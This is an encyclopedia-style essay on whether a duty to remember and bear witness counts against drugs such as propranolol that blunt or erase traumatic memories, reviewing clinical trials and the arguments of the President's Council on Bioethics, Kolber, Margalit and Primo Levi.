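# The duty to remember and bear witness as an objection to erasing memories

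## Memory erasure, memory blunting and kinds of duty

The duty to remember is a moral requirement to preserve, or ensure the preservation of, the memory of certain people or events, especially grave wrongs and their victims. The philosopher Marina Trakas, in *Ethics and Memory*, traces the phrase to French intellectual circles of the 1970s. It later became associated with the Holocaust. The duty has mostly concerned what nations and communities owe to the past. With research on drugs that act on memory, it has also come to be applied to individuals. Some critics object to these drugs because a victim or witness who takes one may lose something other people need, such as the ability to testify. The US President's Council on Bioethics made an influential version of this objection in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). A similar question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task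 over many steps, because their operators can delete an agent's stored records of its past actions.

The strength of the objection depends partly on what the drugs can do and partly on what kind of duty the critics have in mind.

### Facts and feelings in a memory

Suppose a van runs a red light, hits a woman's car and kills a cyclist. The woman escapes with bruises. Three hours later, in the emergency department, a doctor offers her a pill.

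Her memory of the crash has factual content: the light was red, the van did not brake, the cyclist wore a yellow jacket. It also has emotional force, which she feels as a pounding heart and a wave of dread whenever the crash comes to mind. Memory erasure removes content, so that she no longer recalls the crash or some part of it. Memory blunting weakens the emotional force and leaves most of the content in place. A month after an erasing pill, she could not tell the police what colour the light was. A month after a blunting pill she could, and her hands would not shake while she told them. (The legal scholar Adam Kolber's term "memory dampening" is wider: it covers blunting and some loss of content as well.)

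Researchers in this field aim to blunt memories. The psychiatrist Roger Pitman, who ran the first trial of a pill for this purpose, told the Harvard Gazette (2004) that the aim was "not to make people forget their traumatic experiences" but to reduce the memories to an intensity that a person can easily live with. *Effects of Propranolol, a β-noradrenergic Antagonist, on Memory Consolidation and Reconsolidation*, a mouse study, says that most patients want their memories to stop bothering them, not to lose them.

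Erasing the woman's memory would prevent her from telling the police and the cyclist's family what she saw. She could still tell them if the memory were only blunted, so an objection to blunting needs another basis. It might be that a person ought to feel horror at horrible things, or that facts may fade along with feelings.

That worry has some basis. *Mechanisms of emotional arousal and lasting declarative memory* (Cahill and McGaugh, 1998) reviews evidence that emotional arousal strengthens factual memory too, which is why people tend to remember upsetting events in unusual detail. A drug that cancels this effect could leave the woman remembering fewer details of the crash, even if it doesn't erase the memory.

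### Consolidation and reconsolidation

A new memory is unstable at first and takes several hours to settle into long-term storage, a process called consolidation. Stress hormones such as adrenaline strengthen consolidation through the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that influences how firmly other regions store an experience. In the animal experiments that Cahill and McGaugh describe, an injection of adrenaline improved memory of a painful shock only if the animals received it shortly after the training.

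Propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure, enters the brain and blocks some of the receptors on which adrenaline acts. Pitman hypothesized that a surge of adrenaline during a terrible event makes the memory too strong, and that this later leads to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive the event, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly on edge. If he was right, the drug has to be given while the memory is still forming, so the doctor has to ask the woman on the day of the crash, before anyone can know whether she will develop PTSD.

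Reconsolidation would give her a later opportunity. A recalled memory becomes changeable for a short time, and reconsolidation is the process by which it settles again. *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* (2000) describes the founding experiment. Researchers taught rats to fear a signal by pairing it with a shock, and reminded them of it one day or 14 days later. Shortly after the reminder, they infused the amygdala with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. On later tests the rats had amnesia. The memory stayed intact when the infusion was given without a reminder or six hours after one.

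Amnesia here means that the rats no longer behaved as if they were afraid. Rats cannot report what they recall, so the experiment could not show whether the drug had erased the memory or blunted it. If human memories behave the same way, the practical benefit is that the woman can go home without the pill, see how she copes, and return years later to recall the crash in a clinic under the influence of a drug.

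### The slide story and the emergency-room trial

Larry Cahill and colleagues carried out the best-known human experiment in 1994, which O'Carroll, Drysdale and colleagues (1999) describe in *Stimulation of the noradrenergic system enhances and blockade reduces memory*. Healthy young adults took either 40 mg of propranolol or a placebo. An hour later they watched slides with one of two spoken stories. One story was neutral. In the other, a boy has a serious car crash, nearly dies, and has his feet surgically reattached. A week later the researchers gave everyone a surprise memory test. Propranolol had impaired recall and recognition of the upsetting middle part of that story, but not the rest.

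The test measured how much people remembered, so it is evidence that the drug removes the extra detail that emotion adds. It gives no direct evidence of blunting. The President's Council on Bioethics inferred a change of feeling from this test of recall when it wrote that the people on propranolol remembered the sad story at the same "emotional level" as those who had heard the dull one.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. O'Carroll and colleagues used the same story with 36 volunteers and a related drug, metoprolol. Of the four upsetting slides, volunteers on metoprolol recalled 2.0 on average, those on placebo 2.8, and those on yohimbine, a drug with the opposite action, 3.3. *The effect of beta-adrenergic blockade after encoding on memory* (van Stegeren, Everaerd and Gooren, 2002) reports a less encouraging result for the woman in the emergency department. Sixty volunteers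 took propranolol just before the slides, so that it reached its peak only an hour later, and it had no effect on memory. In her case, too, the drug would reach its peak after the event, although a real crash may keep adrenaline high for much longer than a slide show does.

Pitman, Sanders and colleagues (2002), in *Pilot Study of Secondary Prevention of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder with Propranolol*, tested the idea in 41 people who had come to an emergency department after a traumatic event, usually a road accident, and whose heart rate was still at least 80 beats a minute. They randomly assigned 18 to propranolol and 23 to a placebo. Patients took the first dose within six hours of the event (after about four, on average), continued four times a day for ten days, and then tapered off.

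A month later, the propranolol patients had a mean symptom score of 27.6 against 35.5 for the placebo patients, a difference that chance could easily explain. One propranolol patient with very severe symptoms pulled the average up, and a cruder comparison, which counted who scored above and below the placebo group's midpoint, favoured the drug. By three months the scores were nearly equal, at 21.1 and 20.5. The patients then listened to recordings describing their own accidents and imagined them while the researchers measured heart rate, sweating and muscle tension. Six of the 14 placebo patients reacted as people with PTSD typically do, but none of the eight propranolol patients did.

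That last result is the closest the trial came to showing blunting, and it is based on 22 people. By that stage, half or fewer of the original patients in the propranolol group remained. Nobody checked how accurately the patients remembered the facts of their accidents. The Council's summary, that people on propranolol had a measurably lower incidence of symptoms after one month, made the drug look more effective than the averages did.

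### Where the clinical evidence stands

Later research has given little support to propranolol as a preventive, so a doctor who offered it to the woman today could not honestly promise her much. A 2016 review, *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma*, reports that two further controlled studies, one of them by Pitman's own group, failed to show that it prevents PTSD. In *Early pharmacological interventions for universal prevention of post traumatic stress disorder*, Bertolini, Robertson and Bisson found "uncertain evidence only" for propranolol and every other drug they examined.

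Most of the recent work concerns people who already have PTSD, and it relies on reconsolidation. Treatment typically takes six weekly sessions. At each, the patient takes propranolol and, a little over an hour later, reads aloud a first-person, present-tense account of the worst moments of the event. The two main placebo-controlled trials had conflicting results. Brunet, Saumier and colleagues reported in 2018 that, among 60 patients, those on propranolol improved by about 15 points more than those on placebo on a checklist scored from 17 to 85. According to the review *Pharmacological memory modulation to augment trauma-focused psychotherapy for PTSD*, in 2021 Pascal Roullet and colleagues treated 66 patients in much the same way and found no significant difference a week after treatment.

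Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment*, pooled seven studies with 251 participants and found a benefit, which they call preliminary. The studies include both emergency-room prevention and treatment of long-standing illness, and the comparison groups took a placebo, another drug or nothing, so the average result is hard to apply to any particular patient.

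A much larger study, *Feasibility, Effectiveness, and Cost-utility of Implementing a Reconsolidation-Based Trauma Treatment* (Brunet, Durand-Zaleski and Maatoug, 2025), compared reconsolidation treatment with usual care in 332 adults after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Patients on the propranolol course were about five points better off at week seven. After a year both groups had improved a great deal, by 38 and 35 points, and the difference was no longer significant. Because patients chose their own treatment, and 262 of them chose propranolol, even the early advantage may partly reflect differences between the patients who chose each treatment.

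None of these trials set out mainly to discover what happens to the memory itself, but *Specific properties changes of traumatic memory in PTSD patients after multiple reactivations* (Taïb, Birmes and colleagues, 2025) did examine this. In that study, 46 patients answered 19 questions about their traumatic memory before and after six sessions with propranolol or placebo, and the two groups' answers did not differ. In both groups, the patients whose symptoms eased also found the memory less intense and felt less as if they were back in the event. Repeated telling therefore seems to have blunted these memories as well without the drug as with it. The question is still open, and CTIS's *Women victims of violences*, an entry in a clinical trials register, describes a French trial with 76 planned participants that has been approved but has not yet started recruiting.

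Trakas states that no current intervention can reliably achieve selective erasure, the removal of one chosen memory, in humans. In 2009, Merel Kindt's group in Amsterdam used propranolol to remove a fear that they had trained into volunteers with pictures of spiders. Newspapers announced this as memory erasure, but the volunteers had lost only the fearful response and kept the memory, as the science writer Yong (2009) pointed out in *More on propranolol*. Kindt's group later failed to reproduce even the loss of fear, in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*. *Mapping memory at scale*, by Sierra, Ortega-Ferreira and colleagues (2026), reviews animal experiments in which scientists silenced the brain cells that had taken part in storing a memory. The memory did not simply vanish, because activity related to it could shift to other parts of the network.

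Propranolol may still cause small losses of content. The review *Propranolol, post-traumatic stress disorder, and intensive care* cites a finding that propranolol made people's memory of unpleasant images less accurate after they had recalled them, but did not affect their memory of neutral images. The woman's pill would not delete her memory of the crash, but it could conceivably make her forget the yellow jacket.

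### What kind of duty

Now suppose that a much better pill exists, and that the cyclist's parents want the woman to tell them how their son died. A friend tells her that she ought to keep her memory, which could mean several things.

On the mildest reading of the friend's claim, keeping the memory would be supererogatory, meaning that it would be praiseworthy, like giving a kidney to a stranger, but more than anyone can require of her. She would then do nothing wrong by taking the pill. The friend makes a stronger claim if he means that she has a pro tanto duty, a real duty that stronger considerations can outweigh. Years of nightmares might outweigh it, but a week of bad sleep probably would not. Even if the duty is outweighed, she may still have reason to write down what she saw before taking the pill.

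It also matters whom, if anyone, she owes the duty to. If she owes it to the parents, she wrongs them in particular by taking the pill without good reason. They can complain on their own behalf, and they can release her from the duty, perhaps by telling her that they would rather she slept. If she has only a general duty to see that the truth survives, their permission does not free her from it. Trakas lists those to whom the duty might be owed, from family and friends to humanity as a whole, and singles out the dead as an especially complex case; in this case, the cyclist can neither complain nor release her.

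Philosophers take different positions on this scale. In Trakas's survey, Jeffrey Blustein holds that there is a moral imperative to uncover and disclose the truth about the past. Alexandre Erler holds that there are at least moral reasons to remember and testify. This is a weaker claim, because a person can have a reason to do something without having a duty to do it. Matthew Liao and Anders Sandberg reply that such a duty could place an unreasonable burden on individuals.

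Even if it would be wrong for the woman to forget, it doesn't follow that the doctor, the parents or the state may stop her. That claim needs its own defence, since it would let them interfere with her treatment and her mind. People are often within their rights when they act badly. She may refuse to see the parents at all, for example, however cruel that is. Kolber, along with Christoph Bublitz and Martin Dresler, defends a freedom of memory, under which people may keep, change or dampen their memories as they see fit and others have a duty not to interfere. The friend could accept this freedom and still think that she should turn down the pill. Conversely, a legislature might require witnesses to a fatal crash to give a statement before any such treatment, because the courts need evidence, without supposing that a witness who wants the pill is doing anything wrong.

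## The Council's claim that survivors may owe others their memories

The President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by the physician and ethicist Leon Kass, advised President George W. Bush. Its report *Beyond Therapy* includes two paragraphs on the duty to remember, under the heading "The Obligation to Remember", in a long chapter on drugs and happiness. In them, the Council asks what the survivors of atrocities owe to everyone else. The fullest legal reply, Kolber's *Therapeutic Forgetting* (2006), defends a person's freedom to dampen her own memories. But as Kolber notes, the Council never advocated legal limits on the drugs and hardly discussed such limits. Its argument is about what a survivor ought to do with a pill that she is free to take.

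### The argument in the Council's text

The President's Council on Bioethics imagines a person who lived through the Holocaust and whose memories are unbearable. Dulling them might well be good for that person. The Council becomes troubled when it imagines the practice spreading, and it asks whether the human race would gain from "a mass numbing of this terrible but indispensable memory". Written out, the reasoning has four premises:

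- What a person remembers is part of the fabric of her society, so it is not hers alone.
- A community has an obligation to remember certain terrible events, and to remember them truthfully.
- If most of the people who were there dulled their memories, the community would lose something it needs in order to do this.
- The community's obligation therefore falls mostly on the people who were there.

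If all this is right, survivors have some duty to keep their memories undulled and to tell others what happened.

The Council says little in support of the claim about the fabric of society. It mentions that remembering our own embarrassment or the loss of a loved one helps us sympathise with others who are embarrassed or bereaved. Other people therefore benefit from what a person remembers, but it doesn't follow that they have a claim to it. People also benefit from a neighbour's cheerfulness, and she does them no wrong by being gloomy. Besides, almost any painful memory can help someone to sympathise. If that were enough to create a duty, even a jilted teenager would owe it to others to remember his heartbreak.

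The Council supports the community's obligation differently, with an appeal to character. It asks what kind of people we would be if we did not want to remember the Holocaust and tried to make its anguish go away. On this argument, wishing to forget such a thing would reflect badly on a people even if the forgetting caused no further harm. Few readers will dispute this about the Holocaust, but the argument does not settle which other events a community is obliged to remember.

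The worry about mass numbing concerns a harm that arises only when many people make a choice that is harmless when one person makes it. If a single survivor among many thousands takes the pill, the world knows as much about the camps as it did before. The Council expected the drugs to weaken memory for facts as well as feelings. Elsewhere in the chapter, it says that after a terrible event it is often important that "at least someone" remembers clearly. A community could meet that demand even if most survivors took the pill.

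The Council is hesitant about whether survivors themselves have such a duty. It asks whether those who suffer evil have a duty to remember and bear witness, and says that we "cannot and should not" force them to endure their memories for our benefit. In a footnote, it observes that many Holocaust survivors lived fulfilling lives without drugs and without forgetting, but concedes that many would almost certainly have benefited from drug treatment.

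Yet the Council also asserts that the community's obligation "falls disproportionately, one might even say unfairly" on those who experienced the events most directly. If an obligation falls on someone, she has it, so the Council has reluctantly answered yes to its own question. On the most charitable reading, it means that survivors have a pro tanto duty that nobody may enforce and that severe suffering can outweigh.

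Commentators have disagreed about whether the Council supports using the drugs for PTSD. According to Kolber, David Wasserman took the Council to endorse this use without reservation, whereas Kolber himself found it mostly sceptical. The chapter supports both readings, since the Council expects the new drugs to be "a great boon" to people with debilitating memories but some pages later calls their use to prevent PTSD problematic.

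### How the passage came to be written

In October 2002 the Council heard two memory researchers, James McGaugh and Daniel Schacter, describe how drugs might weaken the memory of a traumatic event. Gilbert Meilaender, a theologian on the Council, then wrote an essay on the subject, *Why Remember?*, published in First Things, a magazine about religion and public life. He mainly argues that a human life is a story, and that nobody can know what an event means in the story before it ends. He therefore thinks a person should try to work painful events into her life, with other people's help, instead of cutting them out.

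Meilaender discusses the duty to remember in a single paragraph. He asks whether we have such an obligation and to whom we would owe it, and he suspects that in some circumstances we do. He says that people who forget the evil done to victims cannot tell the story of those victims' lives truthfully, as justice requires, and will fail to see the evil they themselves are capable of. But for him the issue is less whether we have an obligation to remember than whether erasing painful memories diminishes our humanity.

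In that paragraph, other people remember for the sake of the victims. In the Council's version, the victims remember for the benefit of other people, which is a much harsher thing to ask. It is reasonable to want a nation to remember the people it murdered, but much less reasonable to want a woman who survived a camp to stay in pain so that the nation can remember more easily. A survivor who remembers those who died beside her fits both versions. The Council's claim is most plausible in that case, but the passage does not mention the dead.

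The Council's staff first drafted the passage in *“Better” Memories?* (2003), a working paper for the March 2003 meeting. The draft already includes the Holocaust survivor, the mass numbing and the question about a duty to bear witness. The staff left open whether anyone could force survivors to endure their memories, but by October the Council had decided that nobody should. The draft footnote said only that drugs might not be the best way to cope and that many survivors had managed without them. The Council later acknowledged that drugs would have helped many of them. While it grew more sympathetic to the drugs over those months, it also grew more definite about the duty, adding the sentence about a disproportionate obligation. A note to that sentence refers readers to "Our Psychotropic Memory", an essay by Eric Cohen on memory drugs and bearing witness.

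The President's Council on Bioethics discussed Meilaender's essay and the staff paper on 6 March 2003. Kass opened by asking why medicine should not offer painkillers for memory as it does for the body. Most of the replies concerned truth and the shape of a life, but a few members touched on what a society needs. William Hurlbut said that "at least somebody in our society has to face the very worst" or everyone is in trouble. Alfonso Gómez-Lobo had lived for almost two years on the road to Dachau and used to take visitors to the camp, and he was grateful that he had not forgotten it. Neither remark quite shows that survivors owe others their memories, because a few volunteers could meet Hurlbut's requirement and Gómez-Lobo remembered the camp as a visitor rather than a prisoner.

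Michael Sandel was the most doubtful. "The truth ain't everything," he said, and he described hiding gruesome newspaper photographs from his children and even his wife. He was not sure he would give them a pill to forget a picture they had already seen, but he wondered whether that would differ in principle from hiding it. His example is a good answer to the view that people should always face the truth, but a weaker one to the Council's passage on obligation, because nobody needs his children to testify about a photograph.

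### Owing a memory and being oneself

The Council had several other objections to memory drugs that are easy to confuse with this one. It feared that a person with altered memories might no longer quite be herself, that a murder witness who took a pill might come to think the murder less terrible than it was, and that wrongdoers might use the drugs to escape their consciences. Kolber calls many of the Council's worries "prudential", meaning they concern whether the person who takes the drug will lead a good life, whereas the duty to remember concerns what she owes to others.

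The claim that survivors owe others their memories is separate from the worry that erasing memories changes who a person is. A survivor who was the last person on earth would owe nobody her testimony, but she might still have reason to fear that a pill would turn her into someone else. Kolber argues that the worry about identity may well be mistaken, because people constantly edit their memories without drugs, and because a person no longer consumed by trauma can pursue her own projects. Even if Kolber is right, a survivor could feel more like herself after treatment and still have let down the people who were relying on her to speak.

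The argument from identity does not support the argument from duty. In 2025, news reports described work at Tohoku University in Japan on deleting traumatic memories in mice. Burkett (2025), in *Memory Erasure and Forgetting Who You Are*, responded by asking whether people might have moral reason to keep even their worst memories. The title suggests one possible reason, the loss of oneself, but that reason would apply equally to a private grief that nobody else needs to hear about.

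### False solidarity

The President's Council on Bioethics also considers what others owe to survivors. If a people has an obligation to remember terrible events, it should not leave those who suffered them to bear the memories alone. The Council says that the solidarity shown by giving survivors a pill "may, in the end, prove false", because compassion literally means suffering with someone, and a community that hands out pills has excused itself from doing so. Such a community has also not committed itself to preserving the truth of what survivors remember, and the Council fears that its attempt to make the problem go away will cause that truth to be lost.

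A woman who comes home from a camp may find that her neighbours struggle to hear her stories. They can spend many evenings listening to her, or they can pay for a pill that removes her need to talk. The pill is easier for them, and it may benefit them at least as much as it benefits her.

The staff's draft does not contain this argument, which seems to have grown out of an exchange at the March session. Kass asked about people who have neither religious faith nor the strength to be stoical, and who may have no community to help them. Meilaender answered that there might be such people, but he would not base a policy on them because doing so "lets us off the hook of trying to find ways to serve their need". He was objecting to an argument from hard cases, and in the final report the Council makes much the same objection to the drug.

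The psychiatrist Paul McHugh gave the President's Council on Bioethics an example of the alternative. After a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil rig in the North Sea, two groups of workers had to bring out the bodies. One group received no assistance. Psychiatrists from Aberdeen stayed with the other group throughout and kept reminding them how much recovering the bodies would mean to the families. By McHugh's account, the second group got through it without a pill. This is one psychiatrist's recollection of a study, but it shows what suffering with someone might look like.

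Meilaender liked the example but disliked the idea of rescue workers taking a pill in advance. If the pill worked, a person could spend a whole career among dismembered bodies untroubled, and society would have created a group of people to face horror on everyone else's behalf. He said that perhaps nobody should do that work for a lifetime. William May, another member, expected institutions to give people the drug "in order to manage them", whether or not it benefited them.

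These are good reasons to be suspicious of an employer or a government that offers only pills, but the fault is the lack of other help. A nurse can give a patient morphine and also sit by the bed. Treatment for established PTSD already combines propranolol with recounting the trauma. The Council's argument depends on the drug replacing human company, but the Council offers no evidence that this would usually happen.

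Kass's question is also still unanswered. If the woman's neighbours won't sit with her, she gains nothing by refusing the pill, and she may be the only one who suffers for their failure. The argument from false solidarity gives the neighbours a reason to do more, but doesn't explain why she should stay in pain.

### The clinicians' reply

*Beyond Therapy* met with much hostility. According to an article on the medical news site MDedge, many neuroscientists and neuroethicists thought the Council too puritanical and too pessimistic. In *Propranolol and the Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, Henry, Fishman and Youngner (2007) argue on medical grounds that propranolol deserves proper trials, because PTSD is a crippling illness that raises the risk of suicide and this cheap drug might prevent it. Ideally the drug would only blunt the memory. Tens of millions of people have taken it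 for heart conditions or high blood pressure, and no severe memory problems have come to light.

If that is right, the survivor's interests and the community's need not conflict, since she can take the drug and still tell people what happened. Treatment might even help her to do so. The Council had worried that drugs would stop people from working through their memories, but the clinicians replied that in PTSD the memories are often too powerful to work through. Youngner remembered strict psychoanalysts in the early 1970s who opposed antidepressants on similar grounds. Clinicians then learned from experience that psychotherapy is almost impossible with a severely depressed patient, and that the drugs often freed people to work on their problems. The clinicians said research would have to determine whether PTSD is similar. People with PTSD avoid reminders of the event, and giving evidence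 requires them to recall it at length, so an effective drug might make it possible for some survivors to bear witness.

Henry and colleagues are scathing about the Council's main example. They say it is insulting to survivors to suppose that a drug could easily erase the Holocaust, and that the example trivialises the Holocaust in a common way. This is unfair, because the Council wrote about dulling the memory, not erasing it. But the example is still odd, because the drugs the Council had in mind worked only around the time of an event, and the Holocaust went on for years. The example requires a much more powerful drug, which did not exist in 2003 and does not exist now.

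The Council can still say a good deal in its defence. Henry and colleagues concede that people in many of the experiments lost more than emotion, and that nobody knows how much more or how much it matters. They also concede that nobody had systematically studied memory in the millions of patients who take propranolol for high blood pressure, so the reassurance drawn from those patients rests only on their not having complained.

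The appeal to illness also covers fewer people than it appears to, because doctors have to give a preventive pill before anyone knows who will fall ill. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga told the President's Council on Bioethics that 90 percent of people who have a traumatic experience have no psychiatric problems later. If his rough figure is correct and everyone at the scene takes the pill, about nine out of ten will not have needed it, and no medical benefit would offset any loss to their testimony.

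Henry and colleagues themselves describe how the drug could come into general use. Their main fear is that a drug company will repackage propranolol under a new patent. They imagine a brand called "ProBenz", whose makers keep widening the range of experiences that count as trauma until they are advertising it for humiliations at the office. If people took such a pill after every bad day, the Council's worry about mass numbing would be much less far-fetched.

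The Council can add that survivors may have more to give than facts. A listener may need to hear the horror in a survivor's voice to grasp how bad the event was. If so, sharing a blunted memory conveys less, even if every detail is correct. Together these points make a respectable case against giving a blunting drug to everyone who lives through a terrible event. They make a much weaker case against treating the people who are ill, and the Council had already conceded that many survivors would have benefited from treatment.

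### Kolber on memory as homage

People sometimes keep a memory as a mark of respect, whether or not it is useful to anyone. A soldier whose friend died saving his life may feel he owes it to his friend to remember that day as it was. Kolber calls these "homage" memories and reads the Council as asking survivors to keep memories partly out of respect.

Kolber replies that such a memory honours someone only because the person who has it has chosen to identify with it. If the soldier remembers simply because stress hormones fixed the scene in his brain, or because the law forbids him to dampen the memory, he would remember whatever he thought of his friend, so his remembering is little evidence of respect. Kolber concludes that an homage memory loses much of its significance when the person has no choice about keeping it. A drug that would blunt the memory gives the soldier that choice for the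 first time, and if he declines it, remembering becomes something he does for his friend.

Kolber's argument is strong against prohibition, because a legislature that banned the drugs to protect homage would spoil much of what it wanted to protect. But the Council proposed no ban, and it agreed that nobody should force survivors to remember. The Council and Kolber disagree about whether a survivor who is free to take the pill ought to decline it, and his argument does not settle that. People often pay respect by freely doing what they ought to do. A man who visits his dying father because he thinks he should, when nobody could make him go, still honours his father. Kolber accepts that people commonly have obligations to remember, which arise from respect, honour and justice, and says only that it is easy to overestimate their strength.

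The Council could also say that Kolber overlooks the choice survivors make about how to use their memories. Until now, hardly any survivor has been able to choose whether to remember, but many have chosen to speak in schools, write books and say the names of the dead aloud. It would be strange to hold that these acts honoured the dead less because the speakers could not have forgotten. Kolber's argument applies to respect, which is only part of what the Council thought would be lost. A community that wants to know what happened can learn as much from an unwilling memory as from a willing one.

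### The weakest premise

Neither reply seriously weakens the claim that a community should remember atrocities. The claim that memories matter to other people is true if it means only that. The prediction about mass numbing is speculative because it depends on how strong the drugs become, how many people take them and how much of a memory's content they remove. Research could in principle settle all of this.

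The weakest premise is the last one, which assigns most of the community's obligation to the survivors. This would not follow even if the Council were right about everything else. A hospital may badly need a rare type of blood that only one woman in the town has. That makes her blood very valuable, but it doesn't settle whether she has to give it, especially if giving it will make her ill for years. The Council gives no argument for moving from the fact that survivors have the memories to the claim that they bear most of the obligation. It adds that one might call this unfair, but doesn't answer that objection.

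Meilaender asks to whom we would owe such a duty, which suggests a way to repair the premise. A survivor might owe it to the people she saw murdered, who have nobody else to say what was done to them. That is more plausible than a duty to the public, who were never in the camp and who, by the Council's own account, ought to be helping her.

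## What it means to bear witness

To bear witness, in the ordinary sense, is to tell others truthfully about a wrong that one suffered or saw, as a survivor does when she tells people how guards murdered the women beside her. The Council uses the phrase without defining it, but the definition affects whether a drug that dulls the pain of her memory and leaves the facts intact would deprive her listeners of anything. It would if she needs some of the pain to bear witness, but not if she needs only the facts.

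### Knowing, reporting, commemorating and giving evidence

A woman who saw a van run a red light and kill a cyclist knows what happened, but she isn't bearing witness while she keeps it to herself. A journalist who interviews her and writes an accurate article tells others about the wrong, but he relies on her word because he didn't see it. Friends who ride past the junction every year in the cyclist's memory are commemorating him, and people can commemorate even someone who died centuries before they were born.

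Giving legal evidence is closer to bearing witness, and a person can do both in one speech. But a court also hears people who saw no wrongdoing, such as a clerk who watched two people sign a lease. It can order witnesses to attend and decides which questions they must answer, whereas someone who speaks about a camp in a school hall decides for herself what the pupils need to hear.

In *The Ethics of Memory* (2002), the philosopher Avishai Margalit discusses Jehiel Dinur, who wrote under the name K. Zetnik and had desperately wanted to survive Auschwitz so that he could tell people about it. In 1961 Dinur testified at the trial of Adolf Eichmann, one of the organisers of the Holocaust. He told the court that Auschwitz was another planet, where time was different and the inhabitants had no names, and he collapsed on the witness stand. The court could make little use of this in establishing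 what Eichmann had done. Margalit thinks Dinur could not put what he was trying to convey into terms a court would accept.

Margalit nevertheless judges a witness like Dinur by the same standard as any other eyewitness. The witness must have seen the events himself and must tell the truth about them.

### Margalit's moral witness

Margalit is mainly interested in the moral witness, who must meet more conditions than an ordinary witness. He begins with the Russian poet Anna Akhmatova, who spent seventeen months queuing outside a Leningrad prison during Stalin's terror. A woman behind her, whose lips were blue from the cold, asked in a whisper whether she could describe this, and Akhmatova said she could.

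On Margalit's account, a moral witness must have encountered both evil and the suffering it causes. A flood survivor doesn't qualify, because no evildoer caused the suffering, and neither does someone who leaks a wicked plan before anyone carries it out, because the plan has not yet caused any suffering. The witness must also know the suffering firsthand. The central case is a victim, but a bystander can qualify. Margalit mentions a nun in Istanbul who watched the massacre of the Armenians from her window and took great risks to report it. He requires every moral witness to be at personal risk, which may come from belonging to the group under attack or from keeping a record.

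A moral witness's testimony also needs a moral purpose. The writer Curzio Malaparte was a war correspondent on the Nazi side, took some risks to keep a diary, and wrote a vivid book about the atrocities he saw. Margalit does not consider him a moral witness because he treated the atrocities as good stories and comes across as more amused than disturbed. A moral witness must also hope, at least slightly, that somewhere, at some time, decent people will listen.

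Margalit says that his account is partly a stipulation, and the requirement of risk is the hardest part to defend. Someone who watched a massacre from complete safety could describe it just as truthfully. We might admire her less, but her account would be worth as much to the victims' families. The requirement of evil has a better basis, since a survivor of the camps, unlike a survivor of a flood, can tell people what it is like to suffer harm that others intend. This requirement excludes the woman at the junction, because a careless driver is not an evil regime, but she can still bear witness in the ordinary sense.

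Margalit doesn't require a moral witness to be a good person. He allows, uneasily, that someone who betrayed fellow victims to survive may still be a moral witness. He also doesn't require her to be in pain when she speaks. The closest he comes to that is requiring her to be sincere, by which he means that her words should match her emotions and that she should make no concessions to herself.

### Testimony that changes nothing

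Some people bear witness when they have little reason to expect any result. Victor Klemperer kept a diary of daily life under the Nazis, perhaps with no hope that anyone else would read it. Margalit suggests that he was writing to his future self, who might turn out to be the only decent human being left. He contrasts the moral witness with the political witness, such as an antifascist prisoner who gathers evidence as a weapon in the war. The political witness may well be better at establishing the facts. But she gathers them for what they will achieve, while a moral witness thinks her testimony is worth giving whatever comes of it.

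*Memory and Bearing Witness* (Blustein, 2008) begins with a remark by the poet Czesław Miłosz: "Those who are alive receive a mandate from those who are silent forever." Miłosz adds that the living fulfil this mandate by trying to reconstruct precisely what happened. The chapter comes from Blustein's book *The Moral Demands of Memory*, in which he treats bearing witness as having symbolic value. Trakas groups Blustein with Margalit because both think that good outcomes cannot fully explain why people should remember. Remembering can also express care for the people remembered.

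Suppose a woman tells a government commission how her brother died in a camp. The commission already has forty statements that agree with hers, the guards are all dead, and her testimony won't change the final report. Testifying still matters, apart from any results, because it is her way of insisting that her brother's death was a wrong and that he mattered enough for someone to say so. Blustein also connects witnessing with moral agency and with how people represent themselves. Both apply here, because the woman speaks for herself before the commission after the guards treated her word as worthless.

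Her statement, the forty-first, adds almost nothing to what the community knows, so the Council's worry about mass numbing hardly applies to it. If her testimony is valuable because it expresses her care for her brother, the other forty statements cannot replace it, just as other people's visits to his grave cannot replace hers. Erasure would prevent her from giving it, but a blunting pill would not, unless it were so strong that she no longer cared about him. Even if her testimony has this value, she may not owe it to anyone.

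### Levi's complete witness

Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz and wrote several books about it, doubted that survivors were the best witnesses to the camps. "We, the survivors, are not the true witnesses," he wrote in his late book *The Drowned and the Saved*. The typical prisoner died, and those who experienced the worst either never came back or came back unable to speak. Clive James, discussing the book in *Primo Levi's Last Will and Testament*, explains that to survive, a prisoner needed both luck and some advantage over the others, such as Levi's training in chemistry.

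Survivors are therefore an unrepresentative sample. Margalit reports Levi's further point that the advantages that kept prisoners alive also let them learn more about the camps. An electrician could move around the camp. Political prisoners were among those who stayed longest, and sometimes had paper and pencil and saw documents. Many ordinary prisoners did not know which part of Europe they were in. Survivors may have known more than the dead about how a camp worked, but less about what it did to most prisoners.

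According to a Los Angeles Times review (1987), Levi relied on memory in his earlier books but began to question the act of remembering itself in the one under review. He still thought survivors' testimony was all the more urgent, because the saved had to speak for those who could not, as The Conversation's *70 years on, Primo Levi's If This Is a Man* explains.

This poses some difficulty for Margalit's requirement of first-hand knowledge. In 1929 Franz Werfel met Armenian refugees in Damascus, and he later wrote a powerful novel about the massacre they had escaped. Margalit says that Werfel was not a witness, however deeply he felt for them, because he knew of the events only from other people's descriptions. Like Werfel, a survivor of Auschwitz has no first-hand knowledge of the inside of a gas chamber. But she saw people taken there, knew some of them and might have been next, so she can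 testify at first hand to almost everything around the event.

If no survivor was ever a complete witness, the Council cannot object to a survivor whose memories have been blunted merely because her testimony is missing something, since everyone's is. But Levi's point also gives the Council some support, because when so few people came back, a community has more reason to mind losing any part of what they remember.

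### A witness without horror

The Council imagines a man who sees a shocking murder and, afraid that the images will haunt him, immediately takes propranolol or some stronger successor. His brain stores the murder as an ordinary, emotionally neutral experience. When someone asks him about it later, he says, "Yes, I was there. But it wasn't so terrible." The Council thinks that he would, in a sense, have ceased to be a genuine witness.

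One argument is that people judge how bad an event was partly by how they feel when they remember it. A man who witnessed a murder but feels nothing when he remembers it may therefore come to think it was tolerable. He might describe the knife and the killer's coat perfectly and still mislead people about how bad the murder was.

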